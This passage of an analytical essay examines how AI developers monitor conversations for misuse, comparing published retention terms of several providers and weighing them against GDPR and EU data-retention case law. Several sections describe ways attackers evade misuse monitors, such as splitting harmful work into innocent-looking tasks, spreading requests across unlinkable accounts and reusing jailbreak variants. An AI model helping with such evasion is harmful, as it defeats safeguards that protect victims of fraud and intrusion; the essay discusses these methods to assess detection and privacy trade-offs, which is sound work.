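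At a more sensitive setting, the linked monitor caught 85% of campaigns and wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless conversations. To catch as many, the ordinary monitor had to wrongly flag 9%. At 10 million conversations a day, those rates would produce about 430,000 and 900,000 false flags. No company could have people read even 430,000 conversations a day. The benefit of linking also shrinks as harmless traffic grows, according to the researchers, and real traffic could easily contain a far smaller share of attacks than theirs did.

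Some of the gain came, unexpectedly, from catching ordinary jailbreaks. Six people spent two months attacking the monitor, and it caught these jailbreaks too because attackers tend to reuse variations of the same trick across accounts. Anthropic gives a similar reason for its 30-day rule: some attackers try hundreds of slightly different versions of one prompt, and a reviewer can see the repetition only by looking at the requests together. Within a single conversation, by contrast, Brown and colleagues found that the monitor's flagging rate stopped rising after the first several thousand words.

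The same exercise showed that a longer memory can make a detector worse. In an early version, ambiguous sessions stayed in the monitor's memory for too long and caused many false flags, so the researchers changed how it selected its evidence. This counts against keeping conversations for as long as the law allows in case they help.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that conversation history helps much less when an attacker uses accounts the developer cannot connect. All ten defences they tested either failed to stop such attacks or blocked too many harmless requests. To connect accounts, the developer would have to collect from every user identity data such as payment details, device fingerprints and IP addresses. A rule that permits detection across conversations therefore tends to lead to this second kind of collection.

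### Has any developer published what it would lose?

These experiments used simulated attackers, so they don't measure how much real misuse a developer would miss if it stopped keeping conversations, which is the figure that matters most for policy. Anthropic argues that it is "not sufficient" to analyse each interaction separately and discard it immediately, but doesn't estimate how much misuse this would miss. OpenAI makes the same point and says its existing systems for ZDR customers evaluate each interaction individually. It designed Private Safety Processing to address this limitation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* reported that OpenAI planned to publish a technical white paper on the system in September 2026. It isn't clear that any developer has published an estimate of how much less misuse it detects without retention.

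A developer that already keeps conversations could roughly estimate the share of serious misuse cases that it can detect only through retention. It could take every account it banned for serious misuse in the past year, rerun its classifiers on each conversation in isolation, and count the accounts with no flagged conversations. This would leave out attackers whom nobody caught, but regulators and customers could see whether the share is closer to 5% or 50%. Companies could publish the estimate without revealing how their detectors work.

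Until then, the research supports the companies' claim that some misuse shows only across conversations. It doesn't support any particular number of days.

### Investigating after the event

A developer sometimes learns that an account is dangerous only after the damage has begun, when a victim or the police report it or the developer finds a new clue itself. If the developer has kept records, it can use them to find out what the person did and which other accounts were involved.

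The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 is the best-known example. According to Brown and colleagues (2025), the attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against thirty victims around the world and divided the work into small tasks that looked innocent. Anthropic later identified the operation by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. Brown and colleagues add that the response included banning the accounts involved, which suggests that account-level enforcement can work even against a capable group.

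If Anthropic had discarded each session as soon as it was scored, investigators would have had only the scores to work with. The case is therefore good evidence for keeping some kind of record. It is weaker evidence for keeping full text, because neither paper specifies which records Anthropic used, and detailed summaries might have been enough. The records also did not prevent the attacks, which had already started when Anthropic worked out what was going on.

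A second case shows that a record may be of little help before an attack. The 2025 paper also cites news reports about a man who set off a bomb in a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He had asked ChatGPT several questions, including whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, which many people must ask every summer. Even a detector that read all his questions together might reasonably have let them pass, though investigators later found them significant. Since ChatGPT keeps a chat history anyway, a ban on abuse logs alone would not have removed the record.

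For businesses, the more common worry is probably a stolen password. Anthropic says that some of the misuse it has seen involved stolen business customers' credentials, which is difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. A thief's request can look the same as an employee's. To notice that an account is suddenly being used at night or for unfamiliar subjects, the developer needs some record of how it is normally used. That record could consist of times, volumes and broad topics, without any text that users wrote.

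### Checking the classifier itself

A classifier can flag harmless conversations or miss misuse, and measuring each kind of mistake requires different records. To measure wrong flags, the developer can have people read a few hundred flagged conversations, so it needs to keep only the conversations the classifier flagged.

Missed cases are much harder to measure. In the example with 10 million conversations, the classifier misses 10 malicious ones among the 9,989,910 it doesn't flag. Reviewers reading unflagged conversations at random would have to read about a million to expect to find one. Keeping every conversation therefore isn't enough, because nobody has time to read them all. The developer has to search where misses are more likely, for example in the earlier conversations of accounts it has since banned, and that requires keeping the older text.

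A developer can also test its classifier without using any user's data. Akpinar and colleagues recommend using artificial and published conversations so that nobody has to inspect live ones routinely. For their own work, they generated 47,062 model answers and had one person check a selection of the automatic labels. That person agreed with 92.4% of the labels checked. A developer could also have its own staff stage attacks and count how many the classifier detects.

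However, test data can differ from real traffic in ways its makers don't anticipate. The team had left role-play out of its artificial conversations. When it tried its detectors on excerpts from a companion app, the language model flagged 26.7% of the answers for claiming to have a physical body, and many of these seemed to be stage directions in a shared story. The classifiers flagged far fewer, perhaps because they had not been trained on such language, and the researchers couldn't tell which was right without more human labelling. They also warn that a score that means "80% likely" on test data may not mean that on live traffic. Keeping a small random sample of real conversations for a short time would show a developer what its test data had left out, and would collect much less than logging everything.

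### Detecting misuse from less data

Several methods are meant to let companies monitor for misuse while exposing less of what people write. Some reduce what the company records, others what it reads, and others what its staff can see.

Anthropic described an early version, called Clio, in December 2024. Clio summarized conversations and grouped similar ones so that analysts could look for patterns across a very large number of chats without reading each one. Brown and colleagues (2025) describe Clio as a way to reveal coordinated abuse, but note that Anthropic published no quantitative evaluation, so outsiders can't tell how much abuse it caught or missed. Clio was also poorly suited to stopping an attack in progress. Brown and colleagues explain that regrouping all past conversations whenever a new one arrives quickly becomes too slow and expensive, because the work grows with the square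 of the number of conversations.

Clio limited what analysts read more than what Anthropic recorded, because it needed conversations to summarise. A company could turn the method into a partial collection limit by deleting each conversation once it had the summary. The summaries would give reviewers more information than a running score, but might still not distinguish misuse from legitimate work. For example, a summary of a request for help scanning a network fits the security tester and the intruder equally well.

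Another approach is to score only the model's answers, as the detector by Akpinar and colleagues does. On examples labelled by people, 86% of its flags were correct and it found 76% of the cases it should have flagged, averaged over eight kinds of behaviour. Those behaviours were risk factors for psychological harm, such as encouraging users to replace human relationships, so the result doesn't show how well the method would catch fraud or hacking. Magnet is more relevant because it also uses only the answers but targets attacks.

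There is a good argument for monitoring a model's answers to detect misuse. An attacker can lie about the reason for a request, but needs the answer to be useful, and the answer shows what help the attacker actually got. A company that promises only not to keep prompts gives users rather little privacy, because answers often repeat what the user wrote. A model that gives advice about a rash usually repeats the symptoms, and one that corrects a contract reproduces most of it.

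Replacing text with numbers has a similar weakness. *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that the lists of numbers detectors use to compare conversations can disclose sensitive content from the original, even though they look meaningless to a human reader. A developer that deleted its conversations but kept these lists would still hold private information.

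Luo and colleagues therefore encrypt the numbers. Their system, SealCall, checks each action an AI agent proposes, such as sending an email, before the agent takes it. Software on the customer's side turns the proposed action and its context into numbers and encrypts them. An outside service compares the encrypted numbers with examples of unsafe actions using homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data without decrypting it. The service returns an encrypted result that only the customer's software can read, and that software uses it to allow or block the action.

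The encryption worked well. One encrypted comparison took 0.176 seconds on an ordinary computer, and all 760 recorded checks produced the same decision as they would have without encryption. The system was less good at distinguishing safe actions from unsafe ones. On 1,252 proposed actions, it reached an F1 score of 0.840, where F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of unsafe actions caught, and 1 is perfect. Depending on the setting, it wrongly blocked between 11% and 15% of safe actions. It also didn't reliably detect when the same action had become unauthorised. The researchers wrote 80 sets of four cases that differed in what the user had permitted, and the system didn't get all four right in any set.

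SealCall also assumes that the customer is honest. The customer's software prepares the data, holds the key and makes the final decision, so SealCall can protect a bank from a mistake by its own agent without showing the bank's files to anyone else. It would not stop a customer who wanted to misuse the agent, because that customer could ignore the result.

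## What do developers keep today, and who may read it?

How long a developer keeps a conversation depends on the product, the customer's contract and whether a classifier has flagged it. Under the terms in force in early December 2026, the period ranges from zero to seven years. These terms change often. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* lists seven revisions between December 2024 and July 2026, several of them minor.

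### OpenAI's API

When a business connects its software to OpenAI's models and keeps the default settings, OpenAI keeps an abuse monitoring log. It deletes the log's contents within 30 days, unless keeping them longer is required by law or "reasonably necessary to protect our services or any third party from harm". A few services have no such log, including speech transcription and the moderation tool that customers can use to screen content themselves.

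Customers need OpenAI's approval to use either Modified Abuse Monitoring or ZDR, which keep their text out of this log. OpenAI doesn't list its criteria in the documentation and refers interested customers to its sales team. A customer who wants OpenAI to store its data in Europe, Japan or another region outside the United States must first have approval for one of these arrangements or a related one.

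Modified Abuse Monitoring does not affect the product's own storage. By default, OpenAI saves response data from the Responses API, one of its interfaces for developers, for at least 30 days. A customer with Modified Abuse Monitoring may therefore have no text in the abuse log but a copy elsewhere on OpenAI's servers. ZDR turns this storage off, even if the customer's software requests it.

ZDR also doesn't cover uploaded files, saved conversations or custom training jobs, so OpenAI may store their contents. Even with ZDR, OpenAI can hold encrypted intermediate calculations from a prompt for up to 24 hours on the machines that run the model.

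The exception to ZDR that allows human review is for child sexual abuse material. OpenAI scans every image and file that customers submit, and if the classifier detects a possible match, OpenAI keeps the image for a person to check. This exception is narrow, but the classifier can make mistakes. If a hospital with ZDR submitted a clinical photograph of a child and the classifier wrongly flagged it, someone at OpenAI might look at the photograph.

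### ChatGPT and Gemini

ChatGPT stores text for much longer by default, because the app shows people their old chats. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company keeps an ordinary chat until the user deletes it. If someone has used ChatGPT since its launch in November 2022 and never deleted anything, OpenAI has four years of their conversations. OpenAI removes a deleted chat within 30 days, unless it has already separated the chat from the user's identity or must keep it for security or legal reasons. Files that the user saved separately stay until the user deletes those too.

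Temporary chats don't appear in the user's history, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety. Turning off memory, the feature that carries details from one chat into the next, doesn't stop OpenAI from using earlier chats for safety. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* says that safety features may still draw on "limited, safety-relevant context" in rare, high-risk situations. OpenAI's retention page gives no period for that context.

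OpenAI does not state how long it keeps banned content either. Its *US privacy policy*, updated in May 2026, allows it to keep data from a banned account, or banned content, to protect its services from fraud, abuse and other violations.

OpenAI's staff and contractors may read ChatGPT conversations for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to help a user or fix a fault, to handle legal matters, and to improve the models. OpenAI says that it restricts access to authorised people who need it and that it monitors and logs every access. A user can opt out of model improvement but not out of abuse investigations.

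The rule on passing conversations to outsiders is looser. OpenAI's privacy policy lets it share personal data with government authorities, "industry peers" or other third parties if it determines "in our sole discretion" that someone has broken its terms, its policies or the law. The sharing must be lawful. But OpenAI's terms prohibit a lot of conduct that isn't criminal, and a report to the authorities can hurt a person much more than a ban.

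Google deletes Gemini chats after 18 months by default, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* of June 2026. Users can change this to 3 months, 36 months or indefinite storage. If a user turns off the setting that saves activity, or opens a temporary chat, Google keeps the conversation with the account for 72 hours. Google may still use these chats to protect itself, its users and the public, with help from human reviewers.

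Once a reviewer has read a chat, Google may keep it for up to three years, even if the user deletes her activity. Google makes no exception for temporary chats, so review could apparently extend how long it keeps them from 72 hours to three years. Google disconnects chats from accounts before sending them to outside contractors, but this protects a user less if she has described her employer, her street and her illness in the chat.

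### Claude's longer periods

Anthropic still keeps the text of flagged conversations for up to two years and their classifier scores for up to seven, on its API and business plans as well as its consumer products. In 2024, it applied the two-year rule only to consumer and trial services, but kept scores for seven years for all products, whether or not a classifier had flagged the conversation. I'd guess that limiting the score rule to flagged conversations matters more for most people than extending the text rule to more products, because seven years of scores on every conversation would have been a long record of what sort of thing each person asked about.

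Anthropic doesn't explain on its retention pages why it needs these particular periods. An attacker's old requests might well help an investigator a year later, but the published research gives no reason to choose two years over, say, six months.

By default, Anthropic's employees cannot read consumer chats unless the user shares a chat as feedback or enforcing the usage policy requires a review. In a policy review, only designated members of the safety team have access, and only as far as their evaluation requires.

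The change of terms in 2025 mostly concerned training. Before then, Anthropic didn't train on consumer chats by default (Anthropic, *I would like to input sensitive data into free Claude.ai*). Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, described the new terms as a move from opt-in to opt-out. If a user allows training, Anthropic may now keep de-identified copies of chats for up to five years, but only chats the user starts or resumes after allowing it. The ordinary retention schedule still applies to users who refuse. Anthropic also cut the retention period for feedback, such as a thumbs-down on an answer, from ten years to five.

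Under both the earlier and current terms, a user's refusal of training covers only chats that the classifiers don't flag. The earlier terms let Anthropic use flagged chats to improve its detection and enforcement, including by training classifiers. The current version, *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*, also lets the company use them to "advance our safety research", which is a broad category at an AI developer.

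### Models in Microsoft's and Google's clouds

Many businesses use these models through a cloud company, under that company's rules. Microsoft, one such company, first runs classifiers, then scores each customer's pattern of use by how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether it looks intentional, as with repeated jailbreak attempts. A language model may then check a sample of the flagged content without storing it. An employee may review flagged content when the automated review is unavailable or its confidence is too low.

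Microsoft stores text for human reviewers separately, and its documentation gives no retention period for that text. When a customer asked on the company's forum whether an earlier 30-day figure still applied, a Microsoft employee answered that it did (Singh, 2025, *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*). Microsoft revised the documentation that October but didn't add the figure. A bank that needs a firm period should probably get it written into its contract.

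Microsoft offers modified monitoring only to customers who have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme, and it may apply stricter criteria for some advanced models. It also warns that detection may be less accurate without human review. An approved customer can confirm that the "ContentLogging" setting in its account is false. Consumers cannot check this much, but the approved customer still has to trust that Microsoft's systems apply the setting.

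The rules can also differ between two models in the same cloud. Microsoft says that OpenAI can't see the prompts customers send to OpenAI models through Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI models. For Claude, which is also available through Foundry, Microsoft says that Anthropic runs the model and is the data processor. InfoQ (2026) reported that a customer's data may leave Microsoft's cloud if automatic safeguards flag content for Anthropic's safety team. It quoted a Reddit user who said that a client, a large Dutch bank, bars the use of Claude through Foundry because of this arrangement.

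By default, Google Cloud logs a customer's prompts to ordinary Gemini models only if its classifiers detect suspicious activity that needs investigating. Google may keep those prompts for up to 90 days, and authorised employees may read them. Customers with a negotiated Master Agreement are exempt by default, unlike those on the standard online terms. An earlier version of Google's page offered customers on the standard terms a form to request an exemption, but the newest version doesn't mention it. For the Claude and GPT models that it designates as "Advanced AI", Google keeps logs of everything for up to 30 days, unless the model's developer approves zero data retention (ZDR).

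Google Cloud also retains data for other reasons, so exemption from this log isn't the same as zero data retention. Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* lists steps for customers to take in each of several areas.

Google's 90-day retention period isn't necessarily worse for privacy than OpenAI's 30-day period, because it applies to far fewer conversations. In the earlier example, a developer handled 10 million conversations a day and its classifier flagged 10,090 of them. If the developer logged everything for 30 days, it would hold 300 million conversations at any one time. If it logged only the flagged ones for 90 days, it would hold about 900,000, or roughly one for every 330. But if it logged only flagged conversations, investigators couldn't see what an account had asked before its first flag.

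### The terms side by side

The table leaves out the special rules for the most capable models. "Refuse" here means refusing storage or human review for misuse monitoring, because no customer can refuse the automated scan.

| Product | Text kept | Flagged text kept | Derived data kept | Who may read | Can the user refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (consumer) | Until deleted, then up to 30 days; temporary chats up to 30 days | No stated limit for banned content or accounts | No stated period | Authorised staff and contractors, for four listed reasons | No; can refuse training |
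| Claude (consumer) | Until deleted, then up to 30 days; training copies up to 5 years | Up to 2 years | Scores of flagged chats, up to 7 years | Designated safety staff; a small training team if the user allows training | No; can refuse training, except on flagged chats |
| Gemini (consumer) | 18 months by default; temporary chats 72 hours | Up to 3 years once a person has reviewed it | No stated period | Google's reviewers and contractors | No; can refuse review for product improvement |
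| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days in the abuse log | Longer if "reasonably necessary" | Up to 30 days in the abuse log | Human reviewers, not further specified | Yes, with approval, except for suspected child abuse images |
| Claude API | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years | Scores of flagged chats, up to 7 years | Not specified in the retention terms | Storage, by a ZDR agreement |
| Microsoft Foundry (OpenAI models) | No period in the documentation; up to 30 days according to Singh | No separate period | No stated period | Authorised employees, with a manager's approval | Yes, with approval, for eligible customers |
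| Google Cloud (ordinary Gemini models) | None for monitoring unless flagged | Up to 90 days | No stated period | Authorised employees | Exempt by default under a Master Agreement |

Only the business rows include collection limits: OpenAI's Modified Abuse Monitoring and ZDR, Anthropic's ZDR, Microsoft's modified monitoring, the exemption for Google's Master Agreement customers, and Google Cloud's practice of logging nothing until a classifier flags a concern.

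The stated periods, including those for temporary chats, are retention limits. OpenAI and Google may both hold a copy of a temporary chat, though a user might reasonably assume that nobody records it. The rules on who may read chats and why, such as OpenAI's four reasons and Microsoft's manager approvals, are use limits. A consumer's right to refuse training on her chats is also a use limit, because the company keeps the chat in her history either way.

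Anthropic is the only company in the table that gives a separate retention period for classifier scores. OpenAI and Google give no equivalent figure for ChatGPT or Gemini, so users of those products cannot tell whether Anthropic's seven years is harsher than the terms that apply to them.

### What can a consumer do?

Consumers can delete chats, use temporary ones, refuse training and, on Gemini, choose a shorter retention period. These steps greatly reduce how long developers keep conversations that no classifier flags. If a consumer promptly deletes such chats from ChatGPT or Claude, the text is gone in about a month, much as it is for a business on default API terms, which doesn't have to delete anything itself.

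Collection limits do much less once a classifier has flagged a chat. Suppose a woman asks how to find out whether her violent husband has put tracking software on her phone, and a classifier mistakes this for a request for help with spying. She deletes the chat the same evening in case he looks. If she used Claude, Anthropic may keep the text for two years and the classifier's score for seven. If she used Gemini and a reviewer read the chat, Google may keep it for three years. If she used ChatGPT and OpenAI banned the content, there is no stated limit. While the text exists, she depends on the company's staff to open it only for permitted reasons and not to share it with anyone who shouldn't have it.

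She also depends on use limits for everything she hasn't deleted, since the company's abuse investigators may read her chat history too.

Google asks consumers not to enter anything confidential that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see, OpenAI has a similar warning, and Anthropic recommends being thoughtful about health records and passwords. So consumers can limit collection only by leaving things out of the prompt. Leaving out a password does no harm, but an answer about a rash or a miscarriage may be useless without the details.

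Developers have a reasonable case for not letting consumers opt out of the log, since people planning a fraud would opt out too, and a developer knows less about consumers than about a business it has approved for ZDR. But this doesn't explain why the companies store temporary chats that no classifier has flagged. Google already scans ordinary Gemini traffic from cloud customers without logging it for misuse monitoring until something looks suspicious, and it could in principle do the same for temporary chats in the app. It gives other reasons for keeping those chats for 72 hours, such as using the last day of a conversation as context and recovering from a system failure. A developer that deleted unflagged temporary chats immediately would also lose some ability to connect weak signals across them.

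Employers may also have access to conversations on workplace accounts. Administrators of a ChatGPT business account may be able to read its content, and OpenAI makes even temporary chats available to eligible Enterprise customers for 30 days. If an employee asks about an illness in a temporary chat, her company may be able to read it even though it doesn't appear in her own history. In business versions of Gemini, Google lets the administrator choose to keep conversations for a few months, for years or indefinitely.

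### Exceptions without an end date

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reserve the right to keep text beyond their stated periods. They mostly cite legal duties and protection against abuse, and each weakens the promised time limit in a different way.

When the law requires a company to keep a record, the decision isn't the company's, and it can't lawfully promise to delete the record. OpenAI says it may keep such data for as long as the legal obligation lasts. Users can't predict when this will happen, because a dispute that has nothing to do with them can stop the deletion of their chats, as happened when a court order overrode OpenAI's normal schedule.

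An exception for protecting the service is harder to limit, because the company decides when it applies. The exception also has the same purpose as the log, so nearly any argument for keeping a conversation for 30 days also supports keeping it longer. If OpenAI's investigators became convinced that longer histories would help them catch more attackers, they could extend the retention period for a whole class of customers and arguably stay within the policy. A court or regulator could test the extension against the word "reasonably" in OpenAI's API terms, but only if they found out about it.

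Anthropic's terms have the same weakness, despite their precise figures. The company sets limits of two and seven years, then adds that "in all cases" it may retain chats as necessary to combat violations of its usage policy. Read literally, this lets it keep a flagged chat for a third year, so the two-year limit is closer to a description of normal practice than to a maximum. It also lets the company keep the text of a business customer with ZDR, unless that customer's contract rules it out.

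None of this shows that the companies apply their exceptions too broadly, but they could write tighter ones, with a trigger the company can't easily widen and an expiry date. OpenAI's rule on suspected child abuse images has a clear trigger but no stated retention period. A developer could keep text past the normal deadline only for an open investigation into a particular account, and delete the text unless a named manager renews the hold every 90 days. Investigators would lose little, since they presumably know which cases they are working on, and an auditor could count the renewals.

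## What does the law require of this monitoring?

European law limits what data a developer may collect, how long it may keep the data and how it may use them. American law mostly requires companies to keep their promises, although a few states go further. Hardly any of these rules mention misuse monitoring by AI developers, so lawyers work from general principles and from rulings about phone records, credit files and social networks. Much of the law is settled, but courts haven't yet decided whether a developer may log everybody's prompts to catch a few attackers.

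### Purpose, minimisation and storage

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 to companies that offer services to people in the EU, including American companies. Article 5(1)(b) sets a use limit, called purpose limitation. *The Principle of Purpose Limitation in Data Protection Laws* (von Grafenstein, 2018) summarises it as requiring a company to specify its purpose by the time it collects personal data, and not to process the data in ways that don't fit that purpose. Article 5(1)(c), on data minimisation, is mainly a collection limit, because it restricts the data to what is necessary for the purpose. Article 5(1)(e) is a retention limit, which bars a company from keeping data that identifies people for longer than the purpose requires.

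Complying with one of these rules doesn't excuse breaking another, as the EU's Court of Justice showed in *Digi* (2022). Digi, a Hungarian internet provider, copied customers' details into a test database while repairing a fault and then forgot to delete the copy, which a hacker later accessed. The court accepted that testing could be compatible with the purpose for which Digi first collected the details, but held that the storage rule barred a company from keeping the copy once the tests were over. An AI developer that set aside a batch of flagged chats to repair a classifier would likewise have to delete the batch once the repair was done.

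The law measures necessity against a company's stated purpose, so "preventing misuse" can justify collecting more than "detecting cyberattacks" can. Von Grafenstein identified how precise the purpose must be as one of the main uncertainties in this area. But France penalized Google in 2014 for stating its purposes too imprecisely, under the directive that preceded the GDPR (Mayer-Schönberger and Padova, *Regime Change?*, 2016).

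Mayer-Schönberger and Padova thought the GDPR tightened the rules on collection but had a more mixed effect on those on purpose and retention. Under the old directive's exception for statistics, they explain, a company could use customer records to predict what share of its customers would leave, but not to identify which individuals were likely to. The GDPR's recitals keep that distinction, so a developer could use stored chats to count attempted frauds each month but couldn't rely on the exception to score individual accounts.

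In *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*, Biega and Finck rejected the claim that purpose limitation and data minimisation had become obsolete. They cited experiments in which search and recommendation systems lost little accuracy when they used much less data. This evidence has little bearing on misuse detection, because a detector can be accurate on average and still miss the one abusive account in 10,000. They also found that companies have little concrete guidance on how much data is "necessary" and that regulators enforce the principles too weakly. These findings apply better to misuse detection.

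### Thirty days of prompts

A developer that keeps every prompt for 30 days to find cyberattacks needs a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR. Consent would not work, because attackers would refuse it, so the developer would probably rely on Article 6(1)(f), which allows processing necessary for "legitimate interests".

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, adopted its final guidance on this article in November 2026. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) require a company to show that its interest is legitimate, that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and that the rights of the people whose data it uses don't override that interest. The company should document this assessment before it starts processing the data.

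A legitimate interest must be lawful, clearly articulated, and "present and effective". Stopping cyberattacks should qualify, because the GDPR's recitals recognise network security and fraud prevention as legitimate interests. Article 6(1)(f) also covers the interests of third parties, such as the owner of a network an intruder is targeting.

A developer can defend its log as a way to keep intruders off its own service, but not as an archive for the police. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice held that collecting data to help the authorities prevent and prosecute crime is not, in principle, a legitimate interest of a commercial company. The EDPB's 2024 draft of the same guidelines said that a company could rely on this article to report a crime it occasionally comes across, but not to collect data systematically and preventively for the police.

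The EDPB has also confirmed, in its guidelines on the Digital Services Act (the EU's law on online platforms), that legitimate interests may be a legal basis for a platform's voluntary investigations to detect illegal content. Respondents to its consultation welcomed this (EDPB, 2026). The act covers services that carry or host other people's material, and it is debatable whether a chatbot is one of them.

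The necessity condition is harder for the developer to meet. The log fails it if the developer could reasonably achieve its aim "just as effectively" by less intrusive means. The developer could scan prompts without storing them. It could log only flagged conversations, as Google does with ordinary Gemini traffic from its cloud customers, or it could keep only yes-or-no marks for each account, as Isak and Dressman's detector did. Given these examples, a regulator could reasonably ask why another developer needs to keep everything.

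In the earlier example, a 30-day log would hold 300 million conversations, about 3,000 of them malicious. The classifier, which caught 90% of malicious conversations, would already have flagged 2,700 of these. The log would be used to find the other 300, one in a million of the conversations stored, and to add context to those already flagged.

A single missed attack might still do enormous damage, and the alternatives count only if they work about as well. But the GDPR requires the developer to demonstrate that it complies. The developer would need evidence that live scanning misses serious attacks that can be found in logs, and that keeping logs for 30 days catches appreciably more than keeping them for ten. Developers don't seem to have published such evidence.

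If the log is necessary, the developer must still weigh its interest against the effect on users. Under the 2024 draft guidelines, security can't justify excessive processing, and intrusive analysis of the content of communications may count heavily against the developer. In its favour, the developer tells users about the monitoring in its terms, restricts who can read the log, and deletes the log on schedule. Wery (2026), in *Intérêt légitime et RGPD*, reports that the final guidelines are somewhat more favourable to companies than the draft. They allow a company to count in its favour the benefits of its processing and the safeguards that the GDPR already requires. According to Wery, they also say that regulators shouldn't unduly substitute their own judgement for that of a company that acted reasonably.

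For ordinary data, a developer with a narrow purpose, strict access rules and good evidence of necessity would probably pass the test. Without evidence of necessity, the developer should fail before the balancing stage. This conclusion is based on the general rules, and a court might disagree.

Even if the monitoring passes the test, a user may object under Article 21 on grounds relating to her particular situation. The developer must stop processing her data unless it has compelling grounds that override her interests. The woman who asked about tracking software on her phone could ask the developer to delete the chat and explain that her husband might find it. A developer could refuse an objection from a suspected intruder, but it can't lawfully refuse every objection without considering the user's reasons.

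### Sensitive data

Article 9 forbids companies from processing data about health, sex life, sexual orientation, religion, political opinions and a few other subjects unless an exception applies. Legitimate interests are not one of the exceptions. People tell chatbots about all of these subjects, so any log of all users' prompts will contain sensitive data.

The Court of Justice has read the article broadly. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, it held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the ban covers the whole set if even one item is sensitive. In a Lithuanian case in 2022, it held that the ban also covers data from which somebody could infer a sensitive fact. A classifier's label such as "self-harm" might therefore count as health data, even after the developer has deleted the conversation.

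Belgium's privacy regulator applied the article to an app for building custom chatbots in *L’APD ordonnne à une application « Chatbot » de se conformer au RGPD*, published in November 2026. The regulator accepted that the company could rely on legitimate interests to train its model on ordinary conversations, partly because users could reasonably expect this, but held that it needed explicit consent to train on sensitive ones. If the company does not comply within four months, it must pay €1,000 a day for each of two breaches.

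If regulators treated misuse monitoring in the same way, developers would struggle to find an exception that allowed it. They could ask for explicit consent to training and leave out anyone who refused, but consent wouldn't work for monitoring because attackers could refuse it. Another exception covers matters of substantial public interest, but only where EU or national law provides for the processing, and no EU law does so for AI developers' abuse logs in general.

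Developers can respond that they don't seek out the sensitive content and aren't interested in it. In *GC and Others* (2019), the Court of Justice accepted that the ban on processing sensitive data applies to a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", so Google didn't have to check every page for sensitive facts before listing it. A court might extend this reasoning to a log that nobody reads until a classifier flags something. It might also refuse, because a search engine indexes what others have published, whereas a developer chooses to store what people told it privately.

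In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes that would ease this problem. Its draft would confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI systems, subject to the same balancing, and would add an exception for sensitive data that remains in an AI system despite efforts to keep it out. It isn't clear that keeping a log to catch intruders would count as "operating" the system. Regulators were still applying the existing law in November 2026, when the EDPB's guidelines quoted the current text of Article 6(1)(f) and the Belgian regulator insisted on explicit consent.

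### Who is responsible for a business customer's traffic?

The GDPR distinguishes a *controller*, which decides why and how to process personal data, from a *processor*, which acts on a controller's instructions. When a bank builds a chatbot on a developer's model, the bank is normally the controller of its customers' messages and the developer is its processor. The developer therefore needs no legal basis of its own to answer the messages.

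Misuse monitoring complicates this arrangement. Under Article 28(10), a processor that decides the purposes and means of processing becomes the controller for that processing. A developer that searches the bank's traffic for breaches of its own usage policy is therefore probably a controller, even if the contract calls it a processor. It would then need its own legal basis and have to inform the people whose messages it searches, most of whom have probably never heard of the developer.

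A developer could reply that the monitoring is part of the service the bank ordered, because the bank agreed to it in the contract. This argument is fairly convincing when the developer is looking for thieves who are using the bank's stolen password, but less so when it compares the bank's traffic with that of unrelated customers to find a new method of attack, which it does mainly for its own benefit and the public's.

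The distinction matters most for sensitive data. A hospital may process patients' messages under an exception for medical care, but the exception doesn't obviously cover a developer's search for hackers. If the hospital obtains zero data retention (ZDR), the parties have much less to argue about, although the developer still scans each message.

### The rulings on phone records

A 2006 EU directive required telecoms companies to keep records of everybody's calls, messages and locations for six months to two years, so that the authorities could use them to investigate serious crime. The records showed who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. The Court of Justice struck the directive down in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014).

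The judges held that the duty to keep the records was "in itself an interference" with the right to private life, and that access by the authorities was a further interference. They objected that the directive covered practically the entire European population, including people with no connection to any crime. They also thought it likely to give people the "feeling that their private lives are the subject of constant surveillance", the same chilling effect Brookman and Hans feared.

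A state can justify an interference that is necessary and proportionate, so governments tried again with national laws. The court spent the next decade deciding how much data retention those laws could require. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), it ruled out general and indiscriminate retention for fighting crime but allowed retention targeted at particular people or places. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it allowed general retention for a limited time when a country faces a serious threat to national security. It also repeated that retention is an interference whether or not anybody later uses the data.

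Germany's law was the closest parallel to a developer's abuse log. It required companies to keep location data for only four weeks and most other records for ten weeks, with strong security and strict rules on access. The court rejected the law in *SpaceNet* (2022), the clearest judicial statement that a use limit cannot replace a collection limit. It held that rules on access, however strict, cannot by their nature remedy the interference caused by keeping everybody's data.

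The court softened its position in 2024, in a second *La Quadrature du Net* case, about French efforts to stop online piracy. It held that general retention of IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections, need not be a serious interference if companies store them strictly apart from other data, so that nobody can draw precise conclusions about a person's life. Such technical separation would be harder to achieve with chats, because a single conversation can reveal a diagnosis, an employer and a failing marriage.

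These rulings bind states. They interpret the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which is addressed to EU institutions and to member states applying EU law, and a directive that restricts what national laws may require of telecoms companies. A developer that decides for itself to keep a log is in a different position because it can close an account but can't imprison anybody, its users can choose another service, and the court must also respect its freedom to conduct business. The rulings therefore apply to it only by analogy, through the GDPR's tests of necessity and balance, which courts interpret in light of the same Charter rights.

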